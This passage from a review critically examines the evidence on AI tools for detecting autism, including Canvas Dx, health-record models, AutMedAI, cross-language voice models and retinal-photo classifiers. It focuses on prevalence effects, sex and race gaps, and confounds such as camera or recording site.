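Salomon and colleagues describe the higher PPV as an improvement, particularly for girls, whose PPV rose from 60% to 86%. But 63% of the girls with a result were autistic, compared with 29% in the trial. Applying the trial's sensitivity and specificity for girls to this higher prevalence also gives a PPV of 86%. The same calculation for all children gives 91%, close to the observed 92%. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, also describes the real-world results as improved performance, though it notes that PPV depends on prevalence.

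The evidence on age is inconsistent. In ordinary use, a positive result was more often right for children under four than for older children (p = 0.025), and specificity was 90% for the younger group and 67% for the older. In the trial, specificity showed no such difference when children were split at age four, and it was lower for the younger group when they were split at three. Too few non-autistic children received a result for any of these patterns to be reliable. Salomon and colleagues had no data on race, ethnicity or income, because clinics do not collect them through the device.

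### Changes to the device and later studies

Canvas Dx can also change between studies. According to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, a 2025 paper on a toddler checklist, adjusting the device's thresholds in 2023 improved its ability to give results. The update plan that the FDA cleared in 2025 also lets Cognoa add questions. The FDA's summary of that plan, reproduced by Innolitics, mentions required performance checks but none by age, sex or ethnicity. Moving the thresholds closer together would give more children a result, but it could raise error rates more in one group than in another.

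Two newer studies report how the device worked in clinics. One of them, *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025), followed 80 children assessed by specially trained primary-care clinicians. It accepted families who spoke English or Spanish, whereas the earlier trial accepted only English speakers. The device gave a result for 52.5% of the children, and every result matched the clinician's final diagnosis. However, the clinicians had answered one of the device's questionnaires and saw its result before they made the diagnosis. Cognoa sponsored the study, and the company's chief executive, Sharief Taraman, co-wrote it.

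Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026) tested an FDA-authorised autism diagnostic device on 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC (*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*). The device gave a result for 22 of them. It correctly identified 16 of the 17 autistic children and correctly ruled out autism in four of the other five. The clinic's specialists knew the device's result. Only seven of the 28 children were girls. Ten were Black and 11 were Hispanic, but Resnik and colleagues considered these groups too small to compare.

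### Health records from the first year

Engelhard, Henao and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Value of Early Autism Detection Models*, tried to predict autism from babies' existing medical records, such as diagnoses, procedures, medicines, laboratory results and visits, without asking parents anything. The data covered 45,080 children born between 2006 and 2019 who used Duke University's health system in North Carolina, 924 of whom were autistic.

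The researchers used a Cox model, which estimates the rate of autism diagnosis at age t:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline rate at that age, each x is a piece of information from the record, and each b is its weight. If a child leaves the health system at four without a diagnosis, the model treats the child as undiagnosed up to that age but possibly diagnosed later. For the main test, Engelhard and colleagues counted children as non-autistic only if their records continued to age eight without an autism diagnosis.

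With records from the first 30 days of life, the model identified 45.5% of autistic children at a specificity of 90%. Its AUC was about 0.76 and hardly improved with records from the whole first year. PPV at 30 days was 23%. However, about 6% of the children in this calculation were autistic, partly because the eight-year rule removed only non-autistic children. At the US rate of 1 in 31 (about 3%), PPV would be about 13%.

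The AUC was higher for girls than for boys, and for white children than for Black children. The full sample included 323 autistic Black children and 369 autistic white children, about 2% of each group, so different numbers of autistic children do not explain the racial gap. The test data probably included just over 70 autistic girls, many more than the Canvas Dx studies did.

However, Engelhard and colleagues compared the groups by AUC and average PPV, so the model could still miss more autistic girls than boys at a shared threshold. This is more likely if the model uses sex as part of its demographic information, especially in the first weeks, because boys would then start with higher scores.

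Late diagnosis could also distort the comparisons. Half of the autistic children were diagnosed after the age of 5.2, and a quarter after 7.6. Children diagnosed after the age of eight or at another hospital may count as non-autistic in the test. If this happens more often to Black children, the model's AUC for them could be too low even if it ranks them correctly. Engelhard and colleagues warn that their labels, which come from billing codes, reflect the known bias against diagnosing girls.

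The model also worked less well among children with other conditions. Its AUC was 0.78 for children with no other neurodevelopmental diagnosis, 0.70 for those with other neurodevelopmental conditions and 0.65 for those with ADHD. At strict thresholds, though, it found a larger share of the autistic children who had other conditions than of those who didn't. It may therefore partly detect medical or developmental difficulties in general, as the Taiwanese questionnaire models seemed to do.

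### Unequal care leaves unequal records

Health records reflect a child's contact with doctors as well as the child's health. Suppose that 60% of autistic babies and 30% of other babies have feeding problems, and that a model flags any baby whose record mentions one. Suppose also that doctors record 90% of these problems in families who attend every check-up, but only half in families who can attend only a few.

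The model would flag 54% of the autistic babies in the first group but only 30% in the second. It would also wrongly flag 27% of the non-autistic babies in the first group and 15% in the second. Feeding problems are equally common in both groups, but the model counts a missing entry as no problem.

A test may not reveal this gap, because autistic children who rarely see a doctor often have no diagnosis in their records and are therefore left out of the sensitivity calculation. Engelhard and colleagues required a visit in the first 30 days and at least two in the first year, which excluded the babies who received the least care. They acknowledge that the model is unlikely to work for children without access to health care.

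Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. The model performed differently for children born before and after Duke switched to Epic's record system in 2013. Engelhard and colleagues suggest that the newer records were more detailed, but diagnostic practice or the families using Duke could also have changed over that time.

Other health-record models provide only a little more evidence by group. Engelhard and colleagues cite a model based on insurance claims that identified 52% of autistic children by about age three. Of the children it flagged, 16% of the boys and 19% of the girls were autistic (the positive predictive value, or PPV). Because autism diagnoses are less common in girls, a higher PPV at the same sensitivity means the model wrongly flagged a much smaller share of non-autistic girls than of non-autistic boys.

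### AutMedAI and its volunteers

AutMedAI, a model from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, uses 28 pieces of medical and background information that parents report. Rajagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Autism Spectrum Disorder From a Minimal Set*, developed it using data from 30,660 people, half of them autistic. It had an AUC of 0.895, a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 82.9%.

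The data came from SPARK, a US research project that autistic people and their families join online or through 31 university-affiliated clinics. The non-autistic participants were relatives of autistic people, so they do not represent the general population. The autistic participants had a professional diagnosis and belonged to families with the time and interest to take part. About 87% were white. SPARK has no record of race for at least 60% of the non-autistic participants, which makes comparisons of false positives by race less reliable.

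Rajagopalan and colleagues describe the results by race and sex as robust, but the article itself gives no figures for either. They point out that removing sex from the inputs barely changes the AUC, which falls to 0.885. The model therefore does not need sex as an input, but its error rates could still differ between males and females, because autistic girls could score lower on the other 27 inputs.

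The AUC was 0.868 for children under two, 0.920 at two to four and 0.906 at four to ten. It might be lower in practice for the youngest children, because some of the most important inputs are the ages at which a child began to use longer sentences and completed bowel training. Most children do neither before two, so most parents of 18-month-olds could only answer "not yet", whether or not the child is autistic.

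For older children, the inputs depend on parents' memories. The autistic participants were nine years old on average, so many parents were recalling events from six or more years earlier. They also knew which of their children was autistic. A parent who has discussed a child's first words at several autism assessments may remember a delay more clearly than the parent of a child without a diagnosis, and the model could partly learn this difference in recall. Parents of toddlers awaiting assessment do not yet know the diagnosis, so the model could be less accurate for these toddlers. Families also start toilet training at different ages, which could shift scores between cultures, though Rajagopalan and colleagues did not test this.

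The model's AUC fell to 0.790 among 11,936 newer SPARK participants, but most of the drop may come from how the researchers calculated the AUC. The new figure equals the average of sensitivity (78.9%) and specificity (79.1%), which is the result they would get by using the model's yes-or-no predictions instead of its scores. The same calculation for the original test gives 0.817, so the real decline was probably small. Because the newer participants also came from SPARK, this was not external validation.

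In a more demanding test, AutMedAI identified 68% of the 2,854 autistic participants in the Simons Simplex Collection, a separate study of families with one autistic child. The test included no non-autistic people, so it could not measure specificity. Rajagopalan and colleagues also had to match questions between the two studies, and imperfect matches could account for some of the missed cases.

Among the newer SPARK participants, the autistic people whom AutMedAI missed had higher IQs and fewer social communication difficulties than those it found, and were more likely to have ADHD. The Illinois algorithm and the Taiwanese models also missed more autistic people with higher cognitive ability. AutMedAI's PPV was 96% in this test, but 88% of the participants were autistic. In screening at a prevalence of 1 in 31, its PPV would be about 11%.

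### Automated scoring of the M-CHAT

*Self-scoring autism screen overlooks problems in girls* (Griswold, 2016) reported preliminary conference results from an early attempt to automate a toddler questionnaire. A team at Virginia Tech trained an algorithm on parents' answers to the M-CHAT for nearly 15,000 toddlers. The algorithm needed only 12 of the 20 questions, but it missed problems in girls.

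The algorithm sorted boys into low, medium and high risk, but girls only into low and high. Most of the 12 questions were about joint attention, such as whether a child follows another person's gaze. Girls with milder autism could often do this, so the algorithm placed them in the low-risk group with typically developing girls. The article does not report the number of autistic girls or the sensitivity for either sex, so the size of the problem is unclear.

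The team found the algorithm equally effective for Black and white toddlers. A later study of the ordinary M-CHAT in a large paediatric network, cited by Engelhard and colleagues, found that the questionnaire flagged only 39% of autistic children, compared with a pooled estimate of 83%. It performed worse for girls, children from racial and ethnic minorities and children from lower-income families. The study included autistic children who had passed the screen, who made up 278 of the 454 with a diagnosis according to Megerian and colleagues. An algorithm that uses the same answers can weight them differently, but it cannot detect signs that the questions do not cover or that parents do not report.

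## Do voice models work in another language or speaking task?

Voice models analyse the sound of speech and not its meaning, but pitch and rhythm also vary between languages. In Cantonese, the syllable "ji" means "to cure" at a high, level pitch and "two" at a low one. English speakers use pitch for other purposes, such as turning a statement into a question. A model that learns how autistic children sound in one language may therefore have learned patterns that occur only in that language.

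### From a recording to a score

Researchers first remove adult voices and cut the child's speech into utterances, often wherever the child pauses for at least a fifth of a second. Software then measures each utterance. The measures cover:

- Pitch: how fast the vocal cords vibrate, and how much this varies.
- Loudness: the average level, and how it rises and falls.
- Timing: the speed of speech and the length of syllables and pauses.
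- Voice quality: how hoarse, breathy or creaky the voice is, measured partly from small irregularities between one vibration and the next.
- Spectrum: how the sound energy is spread between low and high frequencies.

Some of these measures also depend on the equipment. *Listening to the Mind*, a 2025 review, lists pitch and loudness among the more stable measures across microphones and rooms. But Fusaroli, Grossman and colleagues (2021) left loudness out of *Towards a cumulative science of vocal markers of autism* because it changes whenever a child moves relative to the microphone.

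A classifier then combines the measures into a prediction for each utterance or for each child. Before training it, researchers set aside some recordings for testing, and they must keep all of one child's utterances on the same side of that split. Suppose 50 children each contribute 20 utterances, and a researcher picks a fifth of the 1,000 utterances at random as the test set. Almost every child in the test set will also be in the training set. The model can then learn to recognise each child's voice and link it to that child's diagnosis, so it could score close to 100% even if autism had no effect on speech.

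### From Danish to English

Voice models look fairly accurate in published studies. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of these studies in *Can Natural Speech Prosody Distinguish Autism Spectrum Disorders?* and report average sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. But researchers usually test a model on other children from the same study, who did the same task in the same language.

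Rybner and colleagues (2022), in *Vocal markers of autism*, changed these conditions one at a time. They retrained a published method that had reached 88% accuracy and an F1 of 0.90 (a score combining sensitivity and positive predictive value), using recordings of 132 boys, 74 of them autistic. The Danish boys retold stories and described short animated videos, and the American boys retold stories, which gave three collections of recordings. The researchers removed background noise and echo, calculated 87 measures for each recording and trained a separate set of models on each collection.

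| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| New boys, same task and language | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| Same boys, other task (Danish only) | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Boys speaking the other language, same kind of task | 0.40 and 0.45 |

In the first row, the same procedure produced models ranging from poor to very good, depending on which recordings the researchers used. Small test sets probably explain some of this variation, since the smallest had only 18 boys.

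The models did only somewhat better than chance when the task changed, even though this should have been an easy test. The same boys did both tasks, so the training data apparently included many of them, and the researchers recorded both tasks on the same day in the same conditions. Rybner and colleagues suspect that the models had learned details of the original task.

The models did worse than chance in the other language, and in some cases they misclassified every autistic boy. (The F1 for autism alone would then be zero, so the published scores probably average the F1 for autistic and non-autistic boys.) Danish and English are closely related, and Rybner and colleagues expect more distant languages to be even harder. They also cite an earlier study of English, Hebrew, Swedish and French speakers, which found inconsistent and mostly poor results.

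Language may not fully explain the failure, because the Danish and American recordings also came from different studies with their own equipment and procedures. The American boys were a little older too, although an analysis of boys matched for age gave the same result. Testing the American model on a second group of American boys, recorded elsewhere, would show how much of the failure is due to language.

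The study provides almost no evidence about girls. The American data included only five autistic girls, and Rybner and colleagues left girls out after early tests suggested the models worked poorly for them.

### Finnish, French and Slovak

In *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, Kakouros and Myllylä (2026) trained models on two languages and tested them on a third. Their Slovak data are the best of the three because the same experimenter did the same map-reading task with all the children, 37 autistic and 29 non-autistic, aged 6 to 12.

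The other two groups were tiny and included only boys aged 11 to 13. The Finnish-speaking group had six autistic and six non-autistic boys, and the French-speaking group had six autistic and three non-autistic boys. The researchers recorded the autistic boys during group therapy, in a hospital programme in Finland and at speech therapy clinics in Switzerland. They recorded the non-autistic boys elsewhere, in discussions set up for the research. A model could therefore tell autistic from non-autistic boys by how boys talk in therapy, or by the sound of the room.

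The table compares each result with the score a model would get by labelling every utterance as autistic. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| Unseen language | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy if all called autistic | F1 if all called autistic | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68% | 0.79 | 84% | 0.91 | about 70% | about 60% |
| French | 28% | 0.42 | 57% | 0.73 | about 45% | about 5% |
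| Slovak | 56% | 0.70 | 56% | 0.72 | about 90% | about 10% |

Kakouros and Myllylä describe the transfer to Finnish and Slovak as moderately successful, based on F1. But F1 does not count the non-autistic utterances that a model classifies correctly, so when most utterances come from autistic children, a model can get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything as autistic. In the Slovak test, a model trained on only 21 Finnish- and French-speaking boys had an F1 of 0.70, even though it flagged about nine in ten utterances from autistic and non-autistic children alike and so could not usefully tell the two groups apart.

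The Finnish result is a little better than its accuracy suggests. The model was less accurate than the uninformative baseline, but it flagged autistic boys' utterances more often than non-autistic boys'. Because it was trained mostly on the Slovak children, some of the speech patterns it learned may also apply to Finnish speakers. However, the six non-autistic Finnish boys supplied only 249 utterances. The researchers also noticed that the autistic Finnish boys spoke more expressively, perhaps because they knew the clinicians well.

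The model's accuracy on French was only 28%, so reversing every answer would have raised it to 72%. It wrongly flagged about 95% of the utterances from the non-autistic group, which consisted of only three boys. What it had learned from Finnish and Slovak misled it about these boys, but three speakers are too few to show whether the French language was responsible.

Models trained and tested within one language were not much better. The Finnish model was 84% accurate, the same accuracy as calling every utterance autistic would give. The Slovak and French models were 63% and 68% accurate, 7 and 11 percentage points above the equivalent baselines for those languages. A single model trained on all three languages was 61% accurate, against a baseline of 62%.

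Kakouros and Myllylä found that pitch was among the most informative measures in every language and call it a robust general cue. This doesn't follow, because a measure can be informative in two languages for opposite reasons. If autistic boys had higher voices than other boys in Finnish and lower voices in French, both models would rely on pitch and neither would work in the other language. Boys' voices also break around this age, so one or two boys whose voices broke early could change the comparison in groups of three or six.

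### English and Cantonese

*Cross-linguistic patterns of speech prosodic differences in autism* (Lau, Patel and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that some cues are shared across languages. The study included 66 English speakers in the United States and 48 Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong, aged 6 to 35. Half of each group was autistic. Each person narrated a wordless picture book, and the researchers analysed 20 utterances from each narration.

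They trained separate models on rhythm and intonation. The rhythm measures describe how loudness rises and falls over an utterance, roughly in step with its syllables. The intonation measures are 20 pitch values taken at regular intervals through each utterance.

| Training and test data | AUC, rhythm | AUC, intonation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Cantonese | 0.96 | 0.62 (not significant) |
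| Both languages mixed | 0.89 | 0.56 (not significant) |

The rhythm model worked well on the mixed data, so one model can apparently handle two very different languages if it is trained on both. This test was much easier than Rybner and colleagues', because Lau and colleagues never trained a model on one language and tested it on the other. Their results therefore do not show that a model trained only on English would work in Hong Kong.

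Lau and colleagues suggest that intonation helped identify autism only in English because Cantonese speakers use pitch to distinguish words, which may give autistic speakers more practice in controlling it. The English result might instead reflect sex differences. Among the English speakers, 29 of the 33 autistic people were male, compared with 15 of the 33 others. Guessing that every male was autistic and every female was not would have been right for 71% of this sample, compared with 68% for the intonation model. The autistic and non-autistic Cantonese groups had similar proportions of males, so sex could not have helped there. Lau and colleagues report that a follow-up analysis ruled out sex and age as explanations, but a new English sample with balanced groups would be more convincing.

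### Borrowing speech from elsewhere

Recordings of autistic children are scarce, so some researchers use transfer learning, in which they first train a model on other speech and then adjust it on the small autism dataset. *The Noor Project* (Al Futaisi, Schuller and colleagues, 2025) tested this on recordings of French children repeating 26 sentences. One model was first trained on the voices of autistic children from Serbia and the UK, and another on 960 hours of English speech from people with no connection to autism.

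The models had to separate typically developing children from a mixed group with autism, a related diagnosis called PDD-NOS, or a language disorder. The first model's sensitivity and specificity averaged 94.8%. The same network without the Serbian and British recordings averaged 94.1%, so those recordings hardly helped. That isn't surprising, because they included no non-autistic children for comparison. The model that started with English speech did worse, at 91.5%. The researchers tested every model in French, so they did not test whether training on several languages helps a model with a new one.

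They also tested the models separately on girls and boys. These are the results for the first model, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 34 of 78 recordings (44%) | 45 of 52 (87%) |
| Boys | 48 of 78 (62%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Main test set, both sexes | 74 of 78 (95%) | 195 of 206 (95%) |

Al Futaisi and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards boys because boys supplied about 80% of the recordings. That could well be true, but their test included too few children to show it. Each child repeated 26 sentences, so 78 recordings come from three children, apparently one with each diagnosis. The comparison between the sexes therefore includes one autistic girl and one autistic boy.

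More surprisingly, the model did far worse on both girls and boys than on the main test set, which sex can't explain. The main set's sensitivity is also based on three children, who may have been easy to classify. The headline figure of 94.8% is therefore about as uncertain as the gap between the sexes.

Another reason to distrust it is that the children with diagnoses were recorded in clinics and the others in schools. In *Classifying Language-Related Developmental Disorders from Speech Cues*, Bone, Chaspari and colleagues (2013) found that, in the same French recordings, low-frequency sound alone separated the two groups with an average accuracy of 80%, against 50% by chance. They attributed this mainly to the acoustics of the rooms. Even the silent parts of the recordings helped sort children into the four diagnostic groups.

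### Phones at home

In *Classifying Autism from Crowdsourced Semi-Structured Speech Recordings*, Chi, Washington and colleagues (2022) used videos that parents filmed at home on their own phones, which avoided the contrast between clinic and school. The children were playing a charades or quiz game. The researchers extracted 850 speech clips from 20 autistic and 38 non-autistic children aged 3 to 12, and kept each child's clips together when they split the data. Their three models were 70%, 77% and 79% accurate.

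This is encouraging for recordings with such varied sound quality, but 19 of the 20 autistic children were boys, while 22 of the 38 others were girls. Labelling every boy's clip autistic and every girl's clip non-autistic would have been right about 77% of the time. Young boys and girls sound more alike than men and women do, so a model might not tell them apart very well. But Chi and colleagues give no results by sex, and a model that relied even partly on sex would miss autistic girls and wrongly flag boys. Comparing autistic boys with non-autistic boys in the same data would be a simple check.

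### The cues that carry over

Fusaroli and colleagues looked at average differences instead of training a model. They used largely the same Danish and American recordings as Rybner and colleagues, from 77 autistic and 72 non-autistic children and adolescents.

| Difference in autistic speakers | Danish | American English |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pitch | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer, longer pauses | Yes | Yes |
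| Creakier voice | Slightly | Slightly |
| More variable pitch | Yes | Not clearly |
| Slower speech | Not clearly | Yes |

The two languages share some cues, but models trained on one failed in the other, probably because the shared differences are small. Creakiness differed by about 0.14 standard deviations, so a random autistic speaker would have a creakier voice than a random non-autistic speaker only about 54% of the time. Among the 87 measures available to a classifier, others will separate the children in its training data better, and many of those will be specific to that language or study.

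Pooling studies of natural speech, Ma and colleagues also found that average pitch was 0.35 standard deviations higher in autistic people. With that difference, a random autistic speaker would have a higher average pitch than a random non-autistic one about 60% of the time. The difference in pitch range was larger, at 0.67 standard deviations, but seems less consistent across languages. Lau and colleagues cite studies of Thai and Japanese in which autistic speakers had a narrower range than others, the opposite of the usual finding in English. Ma and colleagues had too little data to test whether language made a difference.

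In their results, neither speech rate nor utterance length differed reliably between autistic and non-autistic people. This finding and the strong rhythm results in English and Cantonese may both be right, although they seem to conflict, because two people can speak at the same average speed with very different rhythms and pauses.

The evidence on speaking tasks is also mixed. Ma and colleagues found no significant effect of whether people told a story, answered questions or chatted freely. *Acoustic prosodic turn taking and language cues in child psychologist interactions* (Bone, Lee and colleagues, 2013) found that voice and turn-taking cues were more informative when a task made greater social demands on the child, and that the best cues varied by task. This fits the poor results Rybner and colleagues got when they switched tasks. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the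 Early Identification of Autism*, a review, describes a test in which children repeated nonsense words. Its accuracy also depended on the comparison group, at 91% against typically developing children but 85% when the group included children with other speech and language delays.

Research on other conditions agrees with the autism studies. *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks* (2026) found that timing cues to cognitive impairment held up in Spanish, Mandarin, English and Japanese, while the useful pitch cues depended on the language. In autism, pauses, perhaps rhythm, and a slightly higher average pitch look like the best candidates for cues shared across languages. Pitch variation and speech rate look much more dependent on the language.

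It may also be possible to remove some of a language's influence before training. *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026) subtracted the part of each recording's measurements that could be predicted from the language. This raised the average F1 from 0.52 to 0.87 in languages that were not in the training data. Parkinson's disease affects the muscles used for speech, so its signs may vary less between languages than those of autism. Still, the method would be easy to try on the Danish and American recordings.

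## Can a model learn the camera, room or site instead of autism?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in a study's data but has nothing to do with autism. Suppose researchers photograph 100 autistic children with one camera and 100 non-autistic children with another. They randomly assign 80 children from each group to training and the other 20 to testing. A model that only detects which camera was used would classify all 40 test children correctly, because the random split preserves the link between camera and diagnosis in the test set. In a clinic with a single camera, the model would classify every child the same way.

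A model can look accurate even when the camera is only partly linked to the diagnosis. If one camera took the pictures of 80% of the autistic children and 20% of the others, a model that only identified the camera would have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, close to EarliPoint's results in its replication study. The French voice recordings had this kind of flaw, because one group was recorded in clinics and the other in schools.

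Testing a model at a new site exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut no longer works there. If the new study also records autistic children in a clinic and non-autistic children at school, a model that learned to recognise the setting may still score well.

### A perfect score from photographs of the eye

In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity* (2023), Kim, Hong and colleagues trained models on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The retina is connected to the brain, and earlier studies had found that its nerve fibre layer was thinner in autistic people. The 1,890 photographs came from 958 children and adolescents at Severance Hospital in Seoul. Half of the participants were autistic, and the autistic and non-autistic groups had the same average age (7.8 years) and the same share of boys (82%).

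The models made essentially no mistakes, with an average AUC, sensitivity and specificity of 1.00, and did just as well on four-year-olds. Kim and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00, but they calculated it by bootstrapping, which cannot show uncertainty when a model makes no errors. With about 72 autistic participants in each test set, Wilson's method gives a lower limit of 95% for sensitivity. Even that would be about as good as the best behavioural screening test they cite, which flags 96% of autistic children.

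However, the two groups' photographs came from different sources. The autistic participants joined the study through the child psychiatry department between April and October 2022. The other participants' photographs came from the eye department's files and dated from December 2007 to February 2023. Most of these files had panels at the top and bottom showing the patient's age, sex and examination date, so Kim and colleagues cropped the top and bottom of every image.

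Cropping removes the text, but not other traces of the camera and software. Photographs from different cameras vary in colour, sharpness and brightness, and software differs in how it compresses files. If the autistic participants' photographs shared such traits and most of the others did not, a model could separate the groups without learning anything about the retina. The children may also have differed in ways unrelated to autism. For example, children who visit an eye clinic may be more short-sighted than average, and short sight can change how the back of the eye looks.

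### What the erased images and severity scores show

Kim and colleagues tested which parts of the photographs mattered by blacking out the least important parts, 5% at a time. The AUC hardly changed even after they removed 95% of the image. The remaining area was equivalent to a square of about 50 by 50 pixels, mostly around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They conclude that this area is crucial for recognising autism.

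A shortcut would explain the result equally well. A difference in colour or compression affects the whole photograph, so a small piece would be enough to reveal it. The optic disc is also usually the brightest part of the picture, so differences in flash or exposure might be easiest to see there.

Known differences in the optic disc are also much too small to explain perfect accuracy. *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 autistic participants in Hong Kong with 23 non-autistic participants of the same age and sex, and found that the disc was about 7% wider on average in the autistic group. If the widths follow bell curves, a random autistic participant would have a wider disc than a random non-autistic one only about 68% of the time. Kim and colleagues argue that thinner nerve fibres go with a smaller disc, whereas Lai and colleagues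 measured a larger one, so the two studies may disagree on the direction of the difference.

The severity test compared autistic participants with each other. They had all joined the study within the same seven months, so the models could not use differences between old and new photographs. The models could not predict severity on the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire that caregivers usually fill in (AUC 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.50). They did better with severity on the ADOS-2, which is based on a clinician's observation (AUC 0.74, interval 0.67 to 0.80).

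This drop from perfect accuracy would be expected if the main result depended on a shortcut, but it could also occur if a feature of the retina marked autism without reflecting its severity. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ADOS-2 measures severity more accurately than the questionnaire does. The ADOS-2 result could mean that the retina contains some information about autism, or that children with more pronounced difficulties found it harder to keep still for the camera.

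### Would one hospital's data rule out a shortcut?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using a single hospital may limit how widely their findings apply, but say it let them control the variation caused by different photographic settings. Using one hospital removes differences between hospitals, but it removes photographic differences between the two groups only if both were photographed in the same way over the same period. The groups came from different departments, and the eye department's photographs spanned 15 years, long enough for cameras and software to change.

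Kim and colleagues also tested the models on 962 photographs of diseased eyes from a public collection. The models were much less certain about these than about the hospital's own photographs. Either the diseases or unfamiliar cameras could explain the difference, so this check is inconclusive too. The same collection included 38 photographs of healthy eyes, which Kim and colleagues left out. Testing the models on these would be a quick, though imperfect, check, because models that detect autism from the retina itself should classify most of them as not autistic.

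To test this convincingly, researchers would photograph new autistic and non-autistic children, ideally at another hospital, in mixed order and with the same camera, room and staff. They would then apply the finished model without retraining it. An easier first step would be to retest the model using only non-autistic participants whom the hospital photographed in 2022 with the camera it used for the autistic group.

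Other retinal software is routinely tested this way. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* tested a program for diabetic eye disease on 1,407 photographs from three camera models it had not been tested on before. Sensitivity ranged from 89% to 96% and specificity from 89% to 94%, with no significant difference from the original camera. A program that had learned to recognise the camera instead of the disease would probably have failed this test.

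A shortcut is strongly suspected but not established, because there seems to be no published replication of the Korean result at another hospital and no published re-analysis showing that a shortcut caused it. Re-analysis can be decisive. JMIR Publications' *Retraction* reports that a paper on a model said to diagnose autism from common genetic variants was retracted after a letter to the editor identified errors that had exaggerated the model's accuracy.

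Lai and colleagues' earlier study doesn't count as independent confirmation, because it had a similar weakness. It used the same type of camera throughout, but photographed the autistic participants at three special schools and recruited the others through an optometry clinic. The schools were for students with autism and mild to moderate intellectual disability, so the AI model could also have learned signs of intellectual disability. The model's sensitivity was 96% and its specificity 91%.

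Specificity was 100% for males but 71% for females (five of only seven non-autistic females). Low specificity means more false alarms, although Lai and colleagues interpret it as meaning that the model is more likely to miss autistic females. The model found 90% of the autistic females and 97% of the autistic males, but the sample was too small to establish a difference between the sexes.

Smithsonian Magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an AI Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD* describes RetinaMind, a newer retinal tool meant to detect both conditions. According to the article, the retinal differences are very subtle and overlap heavily with the normal range. That is a reason to expect moderate accuracy from such a tool, and to examine the data closely when accuracy is perfect.

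### Home videos scored by people

One way to stop a model from learning the camera is to have people watch the videos and give the model their answers to fixed questions about the child's behaviour. *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video* (Tariq, Daniels and colleagues, 2018) used this method with home videos of 116 autistic and 46 typically developing children, mostly from the United States. Three raters with no clinical training watched each video without knowing the diagnosis and answered 30 questions about behaviours such as eye contact and smiling. Their answers were the input to eight existing models trained on score sheets from clinical assessments.

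The best model used five answers and had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 77.4%. Only three of the eight models had a specificity above 50%, and one flagged every child as autistic. In a second set of 66 videos, the best model identified 29 of the 33 autistic children and correctly ruled out autism in 24 of the 33 others.

The raters' answers leave out the lighting, furniture and video quality, all of which an AI working directly from the pixels could use. This mattered because the two groups' videos came from different sources. In Tariq and colleagues' initial collection, 39% of the videos of autistic children came from YouTube, compared with 62% of the others.

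Human scoring does not remove differences between the children. The autistic children were on average nearly two years older than the others (4 years 10 months versus 2 years 11 months). Only one of the 27 children over six was not autistic, and all eight models flagged that child as autistic. Parents also chose which videos to share, so the videos may have shown unusually clear signs of autism.

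### The same method in Bangladesh

In *Detecting Developmental Delay and Autism Through Machine Learning Models Using Home Videos*, Tariq, Fleming and colleagues (2019) applied the method to 159 videos of children at a hospital in Dhaka. Of the children, 55 were autistic, 50 had speech and language conditions and 54 had typical development. The American raters spoke no Bengali. The researchers tested the best of the existing models and trained new ones on the raters' answers from each country.

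| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US clinical score sheets | US videos | AUC 0.92 |
| US clinical score sheets | Bangladeshi videos | AUC 0.75 at best |
| US videos | Other US videos | 94% |
| US videos | Bangladeshi videos | About 54% |
| Bangladeshi videos | Other Bangladeshi videos | 84% |
| Bangladeshi videos | US videos | 72.5% |

The article calls some of the percentages accuracy, but it also uses that word for AUC. If 54% is accuracy, the model did worse than calling every Bangladeshi child non-autistic, which would have been right for 65% of them. If it is an AUC of 0.54, the model barely beat guessing. The reverse test is harder to judge because an AUC of 0.725 would be moderately useful, but an accuracy of 72.5% would be almost the same as the accuracy from calling every American child autistic.

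Culture and language may explain part of the failure. Models trained on the American videos relied more on unusual speech and social participation, while those trained on the Bangladeshi videos relied more on eye contact. Tariq and colleagues suggest the raters used physical cues because they could not understand what the Bangladeshi children said.

The comparison groups also differed. The non-autistic American children were typically developing, whereas nearly half of the non-autistic Bangladeshi children had speech or language conditions. Testing the American model only on the autistic and typically developing Bangladeshi children would show how much these harder cases contributed, but the article does not report that result.

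Tariq and colleagues then built a two-step model for the Bangladeshi videos. The first step detects any developmental condition, and the second separates autism from speech and language conditions. Each step had a sensitivity of 76%, but an autistic child is identified only if both steps classify the child correctly. If the first step detects autism as often as it detects the other conditions, the two steps together identify only about 58% of autistic children.

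The Bangladeshi data also show how easily recruitment can create a shortcut. Among the families with recorded incomes, 48 of 50 with an autistic child earned more than 30,000 taka, compared with 13 of 50 with a typically developing child. Classifying every child from a family above that income as autistic would have been 85% accurate. The models had little chance to use this difference because they relied on human scoring, but an AI working from the pixels might have learned to recognise expensive clothes or toys.

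### When software replaces the raters

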